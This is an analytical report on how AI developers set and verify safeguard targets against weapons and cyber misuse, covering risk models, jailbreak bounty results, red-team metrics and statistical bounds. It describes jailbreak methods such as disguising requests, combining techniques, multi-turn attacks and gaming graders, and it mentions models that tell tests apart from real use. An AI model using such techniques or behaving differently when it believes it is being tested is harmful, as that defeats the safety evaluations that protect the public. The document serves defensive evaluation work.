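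The ranges around those figures are very wide. Righetti's 90% interval is 0.02% to 1.4% a year without the AI help and 0.15% to 13% with it. For expected deaths with the AI help, the interval is 1,200 to 305,000 a year. Righetti attributes the width of the baseline estimates to uncertainty about how often trained biologists become radicalised and how bad the worst epidemics would be. These determine the number of attempts and the damage per success, the inputs that a developer can't test.

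The safeguard target depends heavily on which values in these ranges are used. If society would tolerate an added risk of 0.1 percentage points a year, safeguards could fail for about 11% of attackers under Righetti's central figures, less than 1% at the upper ends of both ranges, and 77% at the lower ends. The same model and risk limit can therefore support anything from a weak reduction target to something close to a near-zero one.

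Other forecasts are similar. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records reviewed Righetti's work, and their median estimates went from 0.1% to 0.6% a year. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a survey of 46 experts and 22 general forecasters, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models reached certain abilities. This agreement is some evidence that Righetti's figures aren't outliers, but everyone involved had few historical cases to work from, so they could easily all be wrong in the same way.

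The one useful check on such judgments came in 2025, when the group Active Site ran a randomised trial of whether language models improve people's laboratory skills and asked forecasters to predict the outcome. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters with strong general records did better than specialists in biosecurity or virology. This is a reason for caution about the uplift model, which takes most of its inputs from specialists.

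The forecasters also expected that if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold improvement in skills, the chance of an outbreak would only double. Righetti's model has a similar gap. The number of people able to make a virus rises about elevenfold, but the risk rises sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people belong to groups that Righetti considers less likely to try. A developer shouldn't put a skill improvement from a laboratory study straight into the formula as if it were the increase in risk. (Righetti also doubled the assumed rate of attempts among science graduates, on the grounds that better odds would attract more of them. Clymer and colleagues' fixed number of attempts leaves this out.)

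### How uncertain they are in cyber

Cybercrime is common, so models of its harm start from more data. For each type of attack, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the number of attempts, the chance of success and the harm, then subtracts the same product without AI. It adds up these differences to get the total harm added by AI. Starting from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, it calculates that a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview of April 2026 would add $67.9 billion a year to that cost if anyone could use it through a public service.

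They then work back to a target, using the same division as in the small example. To keep the added harm under $1 billion a year, access rules and safeguards would have to cut attackers' effective use of the model to about 1.5% of what public access gives. For $500 million, the figure is about 0.74%.

Anterola and colleagues call these percentages illustrative, and the description is fair:

- The $500 billion estimate has a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Since everything scales with it, the 1.5% could be anywhere from about 7% to 0.7%.
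- About $50 billion of the added harm comes from simple, high-volume crime such as phishing, against which defenders use AI too. If better defences cancelled three quarters of that, the permitted exposure would rise to about 3.3%.
- Their figures for how much each kind of access restriction reduces exposure are their own guesses. Better ones would need data on how often criminals pass identity checks, evade monitoring or take over honest users' accounts.
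- The $1 billion comes from California's law, where it applies to a single incident. Their total consists mostly of small crimes that would never reach it one by one.

Even the measured input is uncertain. Anterola and colleagues estimate the models' ability from a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which Mythos Preview completed in six of ten runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in two of ten. Two successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from 3% to 56%, and the success rate rises with the amount of computing the tester allows.

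The inputs can be estimated more carefully. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) models nine scenarios separately, each with its own attacker, target and method, and first estimates the risk without AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which sets out the general approach, uses historical rates and incident reports where they exist and has a specialist review each scenario. Anterola and colleagues tried the same approach for biology and decided the evidence was too thin to support any number.

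Righetti had much the same evidence and published an estimate with a very wide range. That seems the better choice for someone who has to set a target, provided they use the whole range. A limit on expected harm applies to the average over the possibilities, which can be far above the middle estimate. If a developer thinks its model without safeguards is equally likely to add 0.1, 1 or 10 successes a year, the middle value is 1 but the average is 3.7. With a limit of 0.1 successes a year, safeguards could fail for 10% of attackers if the developer used the middle value, but for only 2.7% if it used the average.

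Taking the worst plausible value for every input can greatly overstate the risk. If a developer sets four inputs three times too high and they are multiplied together, the result is 81 times too high. Clymer and colleagues worry that evaluations this cautious would raise false alarms and burden companies unnecessarily. It is better to put the caution in one visible place, such as a stated safety margin on the final figure.

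### Compared with what?

The small example used a world without AI as its baseline. A developer could instead count only the model's marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond everything attackers can already use, including rival models. Suppose a rival has released an unprotected model that gives attackers a 1.9% chance of success. A new model that raises this to 2% adds only 0.05 successes a year, so it needs no safeguards to stay under a limit of 0.1. The same model would need safeguards that stop about 90% of attackers if the baseline were a world without AI.

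The argument for using marginal risk is that a safeguard prevents nothing if the attacker can do the same damage with another tool. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies this argument to models that anyone can download, and considers the added risk minimal when a model only replicates what is already cheap and accessible. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* calls the general approach sensible. Marginal risk is also usually easier to measure than total risk.

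Some companies allow themselves to relax their safeguards on this basis, as OpenAI does in its clause on competitors' releases. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework formally let the company justify a deployment by its marginal risk relative to competitors.

Objectors reply by pointing to risk creep, in which each release raises the baseline for the next. If each new model may add 0.1 successes a year, ten releases can add a full success a year even though every developer has stayed within its limit. A percentage limit is worse because the increases compound. Twenty releases that each add 10% multiply the risk almost sevenfold. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns of such exponential growth and rejects judging each downloadable model against the developer's previous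 one.

The LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* argues that the whole concept of marginal risk has become an institutional excuse for unacceptable risks. This complaint has some force when developers release models simultaneously. Three developers could each release an equally capable, unprotected model on the same day, and each could claim that its own marginal risk is zero because attackers could use the other two. Together the releases add 0.95 successes a year, but this accounting holds no developer responsible for any of them.

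Defenders of marginal risk still have a good argument when a single developer is deciding what to release. If one developer holds back while its rivals' models stay available, attackers switch to those models and honest users lose a useful tool. The rise in total harm is a collective problem that one company's restraint doesn't solve.

That answer depends on the assumption that rivals' models will stay as they are. The assumption is safe for weights that people have already downloaded, since nobody can recall them. It is less safe for a hosted model, because its developer can fix a jailbreak or a regulator can order it offline. If two companies each leave a gap open because the other has one, neither gap will close. A developer that uses current tools as its baseline should therefore count only those that attackers are likely to keep.

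A comparable rule in European transport avoids the problem. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes this rule, known by its French initials GAMAB, which says a new system may introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art. Applying it repeatedly to new railways can't make travel more dangerous overall. The AI version usually allows a small increase in risk each time, and it starts from products whose risk nobody has formally accepted.

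One alternative is a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2021, which OpenAI uses for its "High" threshold in biology. But a fixed baseline attributes to the newest model harm that older models already make possible. According to *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, developers don't consistently specify whether their baseline includes modern AI.

The other alternative is a cumulative baseline, which works like a budget. Society might allow AI to add 0.3 successes a year in total, counted from 2023. If three releases add 0.1 each, the fourth may add nothing until someone reduces the risk from the earlier ones. This limits the total, which is what people care about. But somebody has to track the added risk across companies and stop the first few developers from using up the whole allowance, and nobody has that job. A single company can at least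 keep such a budget for its own models.

Until someone does, a developer would do best to make both comparisons. It should use the fixed baseline to decide whether the total risk is acceptable. It can then use marginal risk to help choose which safeguards to work on.

### The safety case as a chain of claims

The calculation yields a target and an estimate of whether the safeguards meet it. Clymer and colleagues put both into a safety case, in which each claim needs its own evidence. The top claim is that the assistant doesn't add harm above the threshold. It depends on everything below:

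| Claim | Main evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant adds serious risk through only one route to harm | Experts' reading of tests of the model's abilities | Weak |
| The developer will correct a dangerous deployment within a month | Its own written policy | Moderate, if it has practised |
| The main red-team test doesn't overstate the safeguards | Skilled, well-paid testers; realistic requests; the same safeguards as in real use | Mixed |
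| The estimate of the time that bans cost attackers is cautious | A separate test, adjusted for illegal methods that testers can't use | Fairly strong |
| The uplift model doesn't understate the risk | Expert judgment | Weakest |
| Risk would stay bounded for at least a month if the safeguards suddenly collapsed | A simulation | Depends on the uplift model |
| The forecast risk is below the threshold | Calculation | As strong as its inputs |
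| The safeguards will stay in place | Commitments; few outsiders able and willing to remove them | Moderate |

The ratings are not part of the paper. The uplift model is the weakest part because it relies on estimates of attempts and damage, and the only evidence that these estimates are cautious is expert opinion. More red teaming doesn't help with this, because testing safeguards doesn't show how many people will attack them.

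The claim about a single route to harm is weak for a different reason. It depends on the experts having missed no other routes, and testing the routes they listed can't confirm that. The red team's requests have a similar problem, because a fixed list will miss some of the ways to cause a harm if there are many. Clymer and colleagues suggest choosing tasks that are especially easy to get the model to help with, or especially close to innocent work. If testers can't get help with those, attackers probably can't get help with the rest.

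One piece of the red-team evidence is weaker now than it was in 2025. The hypothetical developer has to show that the model behaves in tests as it will in real use, and Clymer and colleagues supported this partly by arguing that models couldn't fake good behaviour reliably enough to get through safety testing. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* reports that leading models increasingly tell tests apart from real use. Their other argument is still reasonably strong. Even a model with goals of its own would have little reason to behave well in tests and then help an amateur build a weapon.

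The last claim is that safeguards stay in place. Anthropic had a year of contractor traffic without bioweapon classifiers, which suggests that this claim can fail, so the developer needs to support it with regular checks as well as a promise.

An argument with this many steps limits how small a risk the developer can credibly claim. If the seven claims other than the final calculation each had a 95% chance of being true, independently of one another, all seven would hold only about 70% of the time. Some false claims would make the safeguards useless, which in the small example means 0.95 added successes a year. Even if the safeguards work perfectly whenever the argument is right, a limit of 0.1 added successes a year allows at most about a 10% chance that they are useless, and a limit of 0.001 allows only about 0.1%. Expert judgment about attackers and epidemics won't support the confidence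 that the lower limit requires. For a near-zero target, the developer therefore needs some protection that still works if the argument is wrong, such as keeping the most dangerous abilities away from the public.

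## Choosing what to measure

The calculation of a target ends with a share of attackers for whom the safeguards may fail. No test measures that share directly, because testers aren't a random sample of future attackers. A developer has to write the target in terms of something a test can produce. Suppose 50 testers spend 40 hours each attacking a model and send it 100,000 requests in total. This one (invented) test yields at least six different numbers:

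- The attack success rate per attempt is 0.4%, because 400 requests got a harmful answer.
- Success within 100 attempts is 30%, because 15 of the 50 testers got at least one harmful answer in their first 100 requests.
- The number of universal jailbreaks is two.
- The number of discoveries per thousand queries is 0.02, which is two universal jailbreaks divided by 100 thousand queries.
- The time to a first success is 25 hours, which is how long the faster of the two finders worked.
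- The cost of a first success is $2,000, if the finder's time is worth $60 an hour and access to the model cost $500.

The developer could truthfully announce that 99.6% of attacks failed, and a critic could truthfully reply that someone broke the model for $2,000.

### What counts as a success

All six numbers depend on how harmful an answer has to be before it counts. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, sometimes couldn't reproduce published attack success rates, partly because researchers have no standard definition of a successful jailbreak. Some count any answer that isn't an explicit refusal, while others require a real attempt to answer, or an answer that serves the harmful purpose. If a model responds to every weapons request with two paragraphs of vague generalities, the attack success rate is 100% for a researcher who counts every non-refusal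 and zero for one who counts only useful help.

Rubrics are one way to score partial answers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) built its rubrics by listing the key points in answers from a model without safeguards to each test question. Another language model then checked how many of those points appeared in each jailbroken answer. When people attacked the system, an answer counted as a success if it earned at least half of the unguarded model's score. In the automated tests, covering a quarter of the topics could be enough, so an answer with a third of the key points might count as a success there but would not when people attacked the system.

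MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds AI benchmarks, gives each answer two scores from 0 to 2, one for treating the harmful act as acceptable and one for helping someone carry it out. An answer that condemns bomb-making but explains how to do it gets 0 on the first and 2 on the second. In most categories, a 2 on either score counts as a violation, so an answer that approves of a crime counts even if it gives no practical help. Only the score for practical help is relevant to a target for weapons misuse.

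Testers can exploit the grader instead of beating the safeguards. Sharma and colleagues found that their most successful red teamers mostly did this. Some reworded harmful questions until they were nearly innocent, and others got very long answers that earned points for their length. Many high-scoring answers were therefore much less useful than their scores suggested. In a later bounty programme, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) added 5% to the reward for each additional answer with at least three quarters of the unguarded model's detail, to keep testers from stopping at a bare pass.

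Grading errors matter most when successful attacks are rare. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026) compared its automated graders with human judgments of 600 answers. The graders counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes. These errors are tolerable when half of all attacks succeed. If only one attack in 10,000 succeeds, the same graders would report about 230 false successes and at most one real one per 10,000 attempts, so a person would have to check every reported success. Missed successes are harder to correct because people have little reason to reread answers graded as harmless.

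### Answers that get worse after a jailbreak

An attacker often has to disguise the request, the answer or both to get past classifiers, and this can make the task harder for the model. Cunningham and colleagues measured this effect on Claude Opus 4 with a set of very hard science questions. The model normally got 74.2% right. Its score fell to 49% with one disguise of a kind that had defeated earlier classifiers, and to 32.3% with another, not far above the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions.

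Worse answers especially hinder someone with a long project. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which an attacker has a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step and otherwise gets only partial information. The chance of a detailed answer at every step of a ten-step project is about 0.6%. But the model treats the steps as independent, which they aren't for someone with a universal jailbreak.

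A developer with a reduction target could reasonably give degraded answers less weight, if it has measured how much worse they are. Relying on the loss of quality to meet a near-zero target is risky. The large difference between the two disguises suggests that attackers could find one that does less damage, as Cunningham and colleagues point out. Timm and colleagues also cite newer research in which the loss disappears as models become more capable. (Their own graders check whether an answer is specific and relevant, but not whether it is correct.)

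### Attack success rate per attempt

The attack success rate per attempt is easy to measure and to compare before and after a change, so it suits a reduction target. Sharma and colleagues combined jailbreak techniques to produce thousands of attacks on ten questions about chemical weapons. They reserved 5,681 attacks for testing, all of which used techniques missing from the classifiers' training data. Of these, 86% succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet with only its safety training. With classifiers added, fewer than 5% succeeded, a reduction by a factor of at least 17.

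The result depends on the attacks as well as the safeguards. Sharma and colleagues also used a second collection of prompts, sampled from what human red teamers had sent to an earlier version of the classifiers. These prompts succeeded about 14% of the time against a model with only safety training, probably because the red teamers had watered down their questions to get past the classifiers. The earlier classifiers cut this to 0.5%, a 28-fold reduction. A developer that had promised a 20-fold reduction could be sure it had kept that promise only on the second collection, and neither collection is obviously the right one to use.

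How researchers filter attacks also affects the baseline success rate. Sharma and colleagues discarded attacks that failed even against a model without safety training. This is sensible, since such attacks are of little use for testing safeguards, but it raises the baseline and makes the later fall in attack success look larger. A developer that wanted a low final rate could instead fill the test with weak attacks.

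Developers can also train a model on the attacks that a benchmark uses, so MLCommons keeps its attacks secret. Even so, three of the eight models it tested gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than when asked plainly. One explanation Maple and colleagues consider is that the models refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, whatever it contains. That would lower the rate of unsafe answers under well-known attacks but do little against new ones.

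### Success within a set number of attempts

Success within k attempts measures how often at least one of k attempts works. Real attempts aren't independent, so a developer can't reliably calculate this rate from the success rate per attempt and needs to test it separately.

The two measures can differ widely for the same systems. *Current State of AI Agent Security* (Zou) describes a contest in which 4% of chats led an AI agent to violate its policies, but the attack success rate over the whole contest was 100%. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports on a contest run by the AI safety startup Gray Swan, in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models and every model failed at least once. Both contests tested whether outsiders could hijack an agent, rather than whether users could misuse a model, but persistence matters in the same way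 for misuse.

Cisco tested 15 closed models with about 30,000 single prompts and more than 1,400 conversations in which the attacker could adapt, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*. The attack success rate against Gemini 3 Pro rose from about 18% on single prompts to 73% in conversations, and the rate against GPT-5.4 rose from the low single digits to nearly 25%. Anthropic's models had the lowest rates on single prompts, but their rates in conversations were 11% to 16%. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had a fairly high rate on single prompts but the lowest in conversations, at about 8%.

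An attacker who is allowed several messages can always stop after the first, so extra messages alone can't make a model safer. Something else must have differed between the two tests of Nova 2 Lite, such as the requests or the attack methods. Cisco's results show that the choice of test can reverse a ranking, but they don't isolate the effect of extra messages. They also have limited relevance to weapons, because the content that most often got through on single prompts was hate speech, profanity and specialised advice. Settings also affect the results, since turning on Grok 4.1 Fast's reasoning mode roughly halved its attack success rate in conversations from 88%.

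Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker, launched in December 2026, includes the number of attacks in its score for prompt injection. According to the news site iAfrica, Google's Gemini 4 Argon followed planted instructions 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, compared with 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If the attacks were independent, these figures would correspond to about 0.16% and 17% per attack. Over 1,000 attacks, Argon's figure would rise to about 79% and Nemotron's to nearly 100%, so Argon would still do better but its result would no longer look excellent. In the tracker's tests of chemical and biological misuse, safeguards weakened under sustained pressure.

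A developer can improve its result by choosing a small k, the number of tries per request, or by using testers who don't learn from earlier tries. Timm and colleagues ran a deliberately naive test. They sent each harmful request ten times without a jailbreak and counted the model as compliant if it helped once. This represents an impatient user, not a skilled attacker. A serious test should allow at least as many tries as an attacker would get before a ban.

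Developers who publish the whole curve of attack success rate against number of attempts don't have to choose a single k. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic published prompt injection results for Claude Opus 4.6 at 1 to 200 attempts, while OpenAI and Google published no such figures for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.

### Counting universal jailbreaks

For weapons, a count of universal jailbreaks is closer to the real concern than an average attack success rate. Sharma and colleagues offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that would get a guarded model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying to find one. None of their 113 reports described a jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten questions with at least half of the unguarded model's detail.

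This result and the fall from 86% to under 5% come from different systems, though people sometimes combine them. The participants attacked an earlier prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so few developers could have offered it to the public.

The count of zero also depends on the requirement to answer all ten questions. Nine reports contained answers to at least seven questions with at least half the unguarded model's detail, so a cut-off of seven would have produced a count of nine universal jailbreaks. No report contained more than five answers that matched the unguarded model's full detail. Difficulty also varied widely, with more than 30 reports containing an answer to the easiest question and only four containing an answer to the hardest. A developer that requires a jailbreak to work on every question could get a count of zero by including one question that almost nobody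 can get the model to answer.

Duplicates can instead inflate a count. Ten versions of one trick count the same as ten unrelated tricks, although a developer may be able to fix all ten versions with a single patch. Developers also have to decide whether to count attacks that succeed because of faults outside the classifiers. Sharma and colleagues received one report that seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but it worked because a software error let some text through after the classifier had flagged it. They did not count it against the classifiers. A developer judging its whole service should count such a case, because the answer would be just as useful to an attacker.

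### Discoveries per thousand queries

A count means little without the effort behind it. Cunningham and colleagues therefore divide discoveries by the number of queries that testers sent. They count "high-risk vulnerabilities", which they define as attacks that answer more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half of the unguarded model's score. They tested four systems:

| System | How it works | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Per thousand queries |
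|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier classifiers | One checks requests and another checks answers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 |
| Exchange classifier | Reads each answer together with the request | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 |
| Two-stage system | A cheap classifier sends suspicious exchanges to a better one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 |
| Production system | Also uses signals from inside the guarded model | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 |

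The exchange classifier roughly halved the discovery rate. This is encouraging but not conclusive. If the classifier were no better than the earlier ones, a result at least this favourable would still occur by chance about one time in four. The exchange classifier also guarded a different model, though Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this made much difference.

The rules changed before the tests of the last two systems. Testers got free access and sample questions with the grading rubrics, and the organisers replaced four of the eight questions. They also raised the top reward to $35,000 and paid less for attacks that answered fewer questions. Some of these changes should have helped testers find attacks, while the lower payments may have discouraged them from reporting partial successes. Because of these changes, nobody can tell how much of the difference between systems comes from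 the safeguards.

A rate per query also counts a careless query the same as a carefully prepared one, so anyone could lower the rate by inviting more people to send hopeless requests. Cunningham and colleagues partly corrected for this by counting queries only from users who had more than 5% of their queries refused. This excludes people who used the free access for ordinary work, but not unskilled attackers.

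No participant in the bounty programme found a jailbreak that got the two-stage system to answer all eight questions, but expert red teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort. A low discovery rate among bounty hunters therefore didn't mean the system could withstand the best attackers.

### Hours to a first success

The hours testers spend finding a jailbreak are the closest test measure of the evasion time in Clymer and colleagues' uplift model, and a developer can compare them with how long an attacker is likely to persist. Against the earlier classifiers, testers found four jailbreaks that answered all eight questions, which they reported took an average of 27 hours. Against the exchange classifier, they found only one such jailbreak, which took 100 hours.

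An average over successful testers leaves out everyone who failed. The person who found the one high-risk vulnerability in the production system needed 30 hours, but all the testers together spent about 1,736 hours on that system. The total is a better estimate of the effort a group of similar people would spend per discovery, while 30 hours is a better estimate of what a gifted or lucky attacker needs. The shorter time matters more for a near-zero target, because once one person finds a jailbreak, others can copy it.

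Averages and minimums can also rank systems differently. High-risk discoveries took an average of 33 hours on the two-stage system and 30 hours on the production system. But the production system had the longest minimum time of the four systems, so at least one tester made a high-risk discovery on the two-stage system in under 30 hours.

Time is difficult to record accurately. Sharma and colleagues estimated it from usage logs and calibrated the estimate with surveys, paying testers $50 per response regardless of the hours they reported. Their estimate still ranged from 3,242 to 7,417 hours, and they warn that self-reports may have inflated it. A developer could also make its safeguards look stronger by recruiting beginners, slowing down the service or forbidding automated tools, so hours are comparable only between tests with similar people and equipment.

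### Dollars to a first success

The price of an attack could combine skill, time and computing in one number. But the best-known figures, from FAR.AI's leaderboard of July 2026, include only what an attacker would pay for access to the model. They leave out the attacker's labour and assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools.

FAR.AI started with 67 jailbreak techniques, most of them adapted from public sources, and combined them into 1,500 variants. It generated 1,000 at random, and an experienced red teamer put together the other 500. It then tested every variant against each model in three rounds:

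1. Each variant tried eight harmful requests in each of five domains, which were chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive and cyber threats.
2. If it worked on at least half of the requests in a domain, it tried 24 new ones there.
3. If it again worked on at least half, it tried the domain's full set of 72. FAR.AI called it universal if it worked on at least 75% of them.

The random variants included 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the red teamer's variants included 385 and 231. The random search cost an average of about $58 per universal jailbreak found for Grok and $278 for Gemini. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so it estimated a cost of more than $14,000 for those two.

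The average price doesn't apply to an attacker who wants only one jailbreak, so Timm and colleagues also model an attacker who screens each variant cheaply, tests the promising ones on about 100 requests and stops at the first reliable one. This attacker would pay $102 to $206 for Grok, depending on the domain, and $307 to $581 for Gemini. Without the screening, the price is $719 to $954 for Grok and $1,900 to $6,200 for Gemini. The ranking of the models stays the same throughout, so these prices are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would spend.

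A single price per model also hides differences between domains. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for biology on any of the four models, including Grok 4.5, the $58 model. Its lower bound in biology was therefore about $14,000, the same as for the best-defended models. Grader errors may explain part of this, because FAR.AI's graders missed a third of the real successes in the biology answers that people checked. At that rate, a technique that worked on every biology request would score about 67% and miss the 75% cut-off. But the errors don't explain everything, since ten of the red teamer's variants passed the biology cut-off on the older Grok 4.3.

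The lower bound for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol applies only to fixed attacks. FAR.AI left out methods that search for a weakness by adjusting the attack after each response, because they cost too much to run thousands of times. It acknowledges that these methods can be particularly effective against the strongest safeguards. An attacker who needs only one jailbreak might be willing to pay for such a search.

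A developer could also raise its score by raising its prices, without improving its safeguards. The calculation multiplies the number of attempts by the price of using the model, so doubling the price would double the apparent cost of a jailbreak, and cutting the price would make the same safeguards look weaker.

### A floor that developers can test against

FAR.AI's Minimal Standard requires developers to prevent any known or easily discovered combination of these techniques from reliably producing usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes the standard as built entirely from defences that other developers already use in production.

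Failing the standard is strong evidence that a model's safeguards are weak, because the developer could have copied a working defence. A pass is much weaker evidence of good safeguards, because the standard excludes adaptive attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack in the test, but someone has reportedly found a universal jailbreak for it. A developer with either kind of target could use the standard as a cheap first check and keep its expensive red teamers for models that pass. A government could require a pass when buying AI services, as FAR.AI suggests, but shouldn't accept it as proof that a model meets a near-zero target.

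### Matching the measure to the target

A reduction target might require the share of harmful answers on a secret set of 5,000 fraud requests to fall from 80% to under 4%. A near-zero target might require that none of fifty skilled testers, each working for 100 hours with automated tools, gets usable answers to six of eight weapons questions.

| Measure | For a reduction target | For a near-zero target | What to state with it |
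|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate per attempt | Good, if the attacks and grader stay the same | Poor, because it ignores persistence and grader errors can swamp a tiny rate | The attack collection, the cut-off for success and the model's settings |
| Success within k attempts | Good where bans limit the number of tries | Good, if testers adapt and k is realistic | The value of k and what testers may change between tries |
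| Number of universal jailbreaks | Poor, because counts are small and may include duplicates | Good as a pass-or-fail test | How many questions a jailbreak must answer, and in how much detail |
| Discoveries per thousand queries | Fair for comparing versions under the same rules | Weak, because one discovery may be enough | Who sent the queries and which ones count |
| Hours to a first success | Fair, if testers have similar skills each time | Good, using the shortest time rather than the average | The testers' skill and tools, and how they recorded their time |
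| Dollars to a first success | Good for attackers who want a profit | Fair as a minimum, but weak against attackers with money | Which costs it includes, the price of access and the date |

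## Testing whether a near-zero claim holds

When every attack in a test fails, the developer can conclude only that the attack success rate is probably below some limit, not that it is zero. The limit falls as testers try more attacks, so supporting a near-zero claim takes a large number of them. Real tests support weaker conclusions than the basic formula for this limit implies.

### What a clean test shows

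Suppose each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that all n tries fail is (1−p)^n. Statisticians usually rule out any value of p that would have produced a clean result less than 5% of the time. The highest value they can't rule out is the solution of

(1−p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1−p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1−p) is almost exactly −p, so

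p ≈ 3/n

By the "rule of three", if 300 attack attempts all fail, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 1%. Each further tenfold cut in the bound takes ten times as many failed attempts.

| Rate the developer wants to stay below | Clean tries needed for 95% confidence | Clean tries needed for 99% confidence | Tries needed for 95% confidence if one attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 460 | 470 |
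| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,600 | 4,700 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 46,000 | 47,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 4.6 million | 4.7 million |

If fifty attackers each make 100 tries, keeping the chance that any of them succeeds to 1% requires a success rate of about two in a million per try. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is that low would take about 1.5 million test tries without a success.

A small test often finds no successful attacks even when the safeguards aren't good enough. If the true attack success rate is 0.1%, ten times a target of 0.01%, a test of 500 attempts still has a 61% chance of finding none.

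The bound also applies only to the population of attacks that the testers sampled. None of the 1,000 jailbreaks that FAR.AI assembled at random was universal for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so by the rule of three, at most about 0.3% of such jailbreaks would be. But Timm and colleagues calculate that their techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. If the 1,000 were a fair sample of these combinations, up to about 300,000 universal jailbreaks could remain.

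A target calculated from tolerable harm is usually a share of attackers, so each trial is one person's whole campaign. To support a claim that fewer than 0.1% of attackers succeed, about 3,000 testers would each have to work as long as a real attacker, and all of them would have to fail. At 100 hours each and $60 an hour, that would cost $18 million, assuming the developer could find that many skilled people. If fifty testers try and all fail, the upper bound on the share of attackers who succeed is about 6%. In Anthropic's first bounty programme, none of about 183 active participants found a jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten questions in enough detail. That gives an upper bound of about 1.6% for similar people making a similar effort.

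### Two discoveries against thirteen

If a test finds some successful attacks, the developer can calculate a range of plausible attack success rates. Cunningham and colleagues describe the exchange classifier as a 2.2-fold improvement on Anthropic's earlier classifiers, although the ratio calculated from the printed counts (two discoveries in 226,000 queries compared with 13 in 695,000) is 2.1.

When events are rare across many queries, their count roughly follows a Poisson distribution, which depends only on the expected number of events. The upper end of a 95% interval for that number is the value at which the observed count or a lower one would occur 2.5% of the time. The lower end is the value at which the observed count or a higher one would occur 2.5% of the time. Dividing both ends by the number of queries gives a 95% interval for the rate.

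| System | Discoveries | 95% interval for the expected number | 95% interval per thousand queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier classifiers | 13 | 6.9 to 22.2 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 0.24 to 7.2 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| Two-stage system | 5 | 1.6 to 11.7 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Production system | 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

All four intervals overlap, but intervals can overlap even when the difference between two systems is real, so it is better to compare the rates directly. For the first two systems, the 95% interval for the improvement runs from about 0.5 (the exchange classifier would be twice as easy to break) to about 19 (it would be nineteen times as hard). Even the production system's result could be luck, because a system no harder to break than the earlier classifiers would do at least this well about 15% of the time.

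The improvement may well be real, because Anthropic designed the exchange classifier to stop two kinds of attack that had beaten its predecessor, and the one jailbreak that got answers to all eight questions took much longer to find. But the counts add little evidence, since testers would need to send roughly 2.5 million queries to each system to have an 80% chance of confirming a true halving of the discovery rate.

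Finding no universal jailbreaks in the production system is also weak evidence that it improved on the earlier classifiers. Testers of those classifiers found four jailbreaks that got answers to all eight questions. If such jailbreaks had been as easy to find in the production system, testers would still have had about a 32% chance of finding none in 198,000 queries.

### Why real tests are weaker than the formula

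The rule of three assumes independent tries, but a tester who has a poor idea may send a thousand versions of it. Suppose 30 testers make 1,000 tries each and all 30,000 fail. If the tries were independent, the upper bound on the success rate would be 0.01%. If each tester's tries always succeeded or failed together, the test would amount to only 30 independent tries, and the bound would be about 10%.

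For cases in between, survey statisticians divide the number of tries by 1 + (m−1)ρ, where m is the number of tries per person and ρ is the correlation between one person's tries. With 1,000 tries per person, a correlation of only 0.01 makes 30,000 tries equivalent to about 2,700 independent ones, and the bound rises to 0.11%. Developers rarely know ρ, so counting testers, or clearly different methods of attack, is safer than counting tries.

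Grading errors weaken the result further. If a grader misses a share g of real successes at random, the bound becomes 3/(n(1−g)). FAR.AI's graders missed 23.6%, which would raise the number of clean tries needed for a 0.01% bound from 30,000 to about 39,000. The correction is small because it assumes random misses. If a grader consistently fails to recognise harmful answers in some disguised form, no number of extra tries will reveal that the disguise works.

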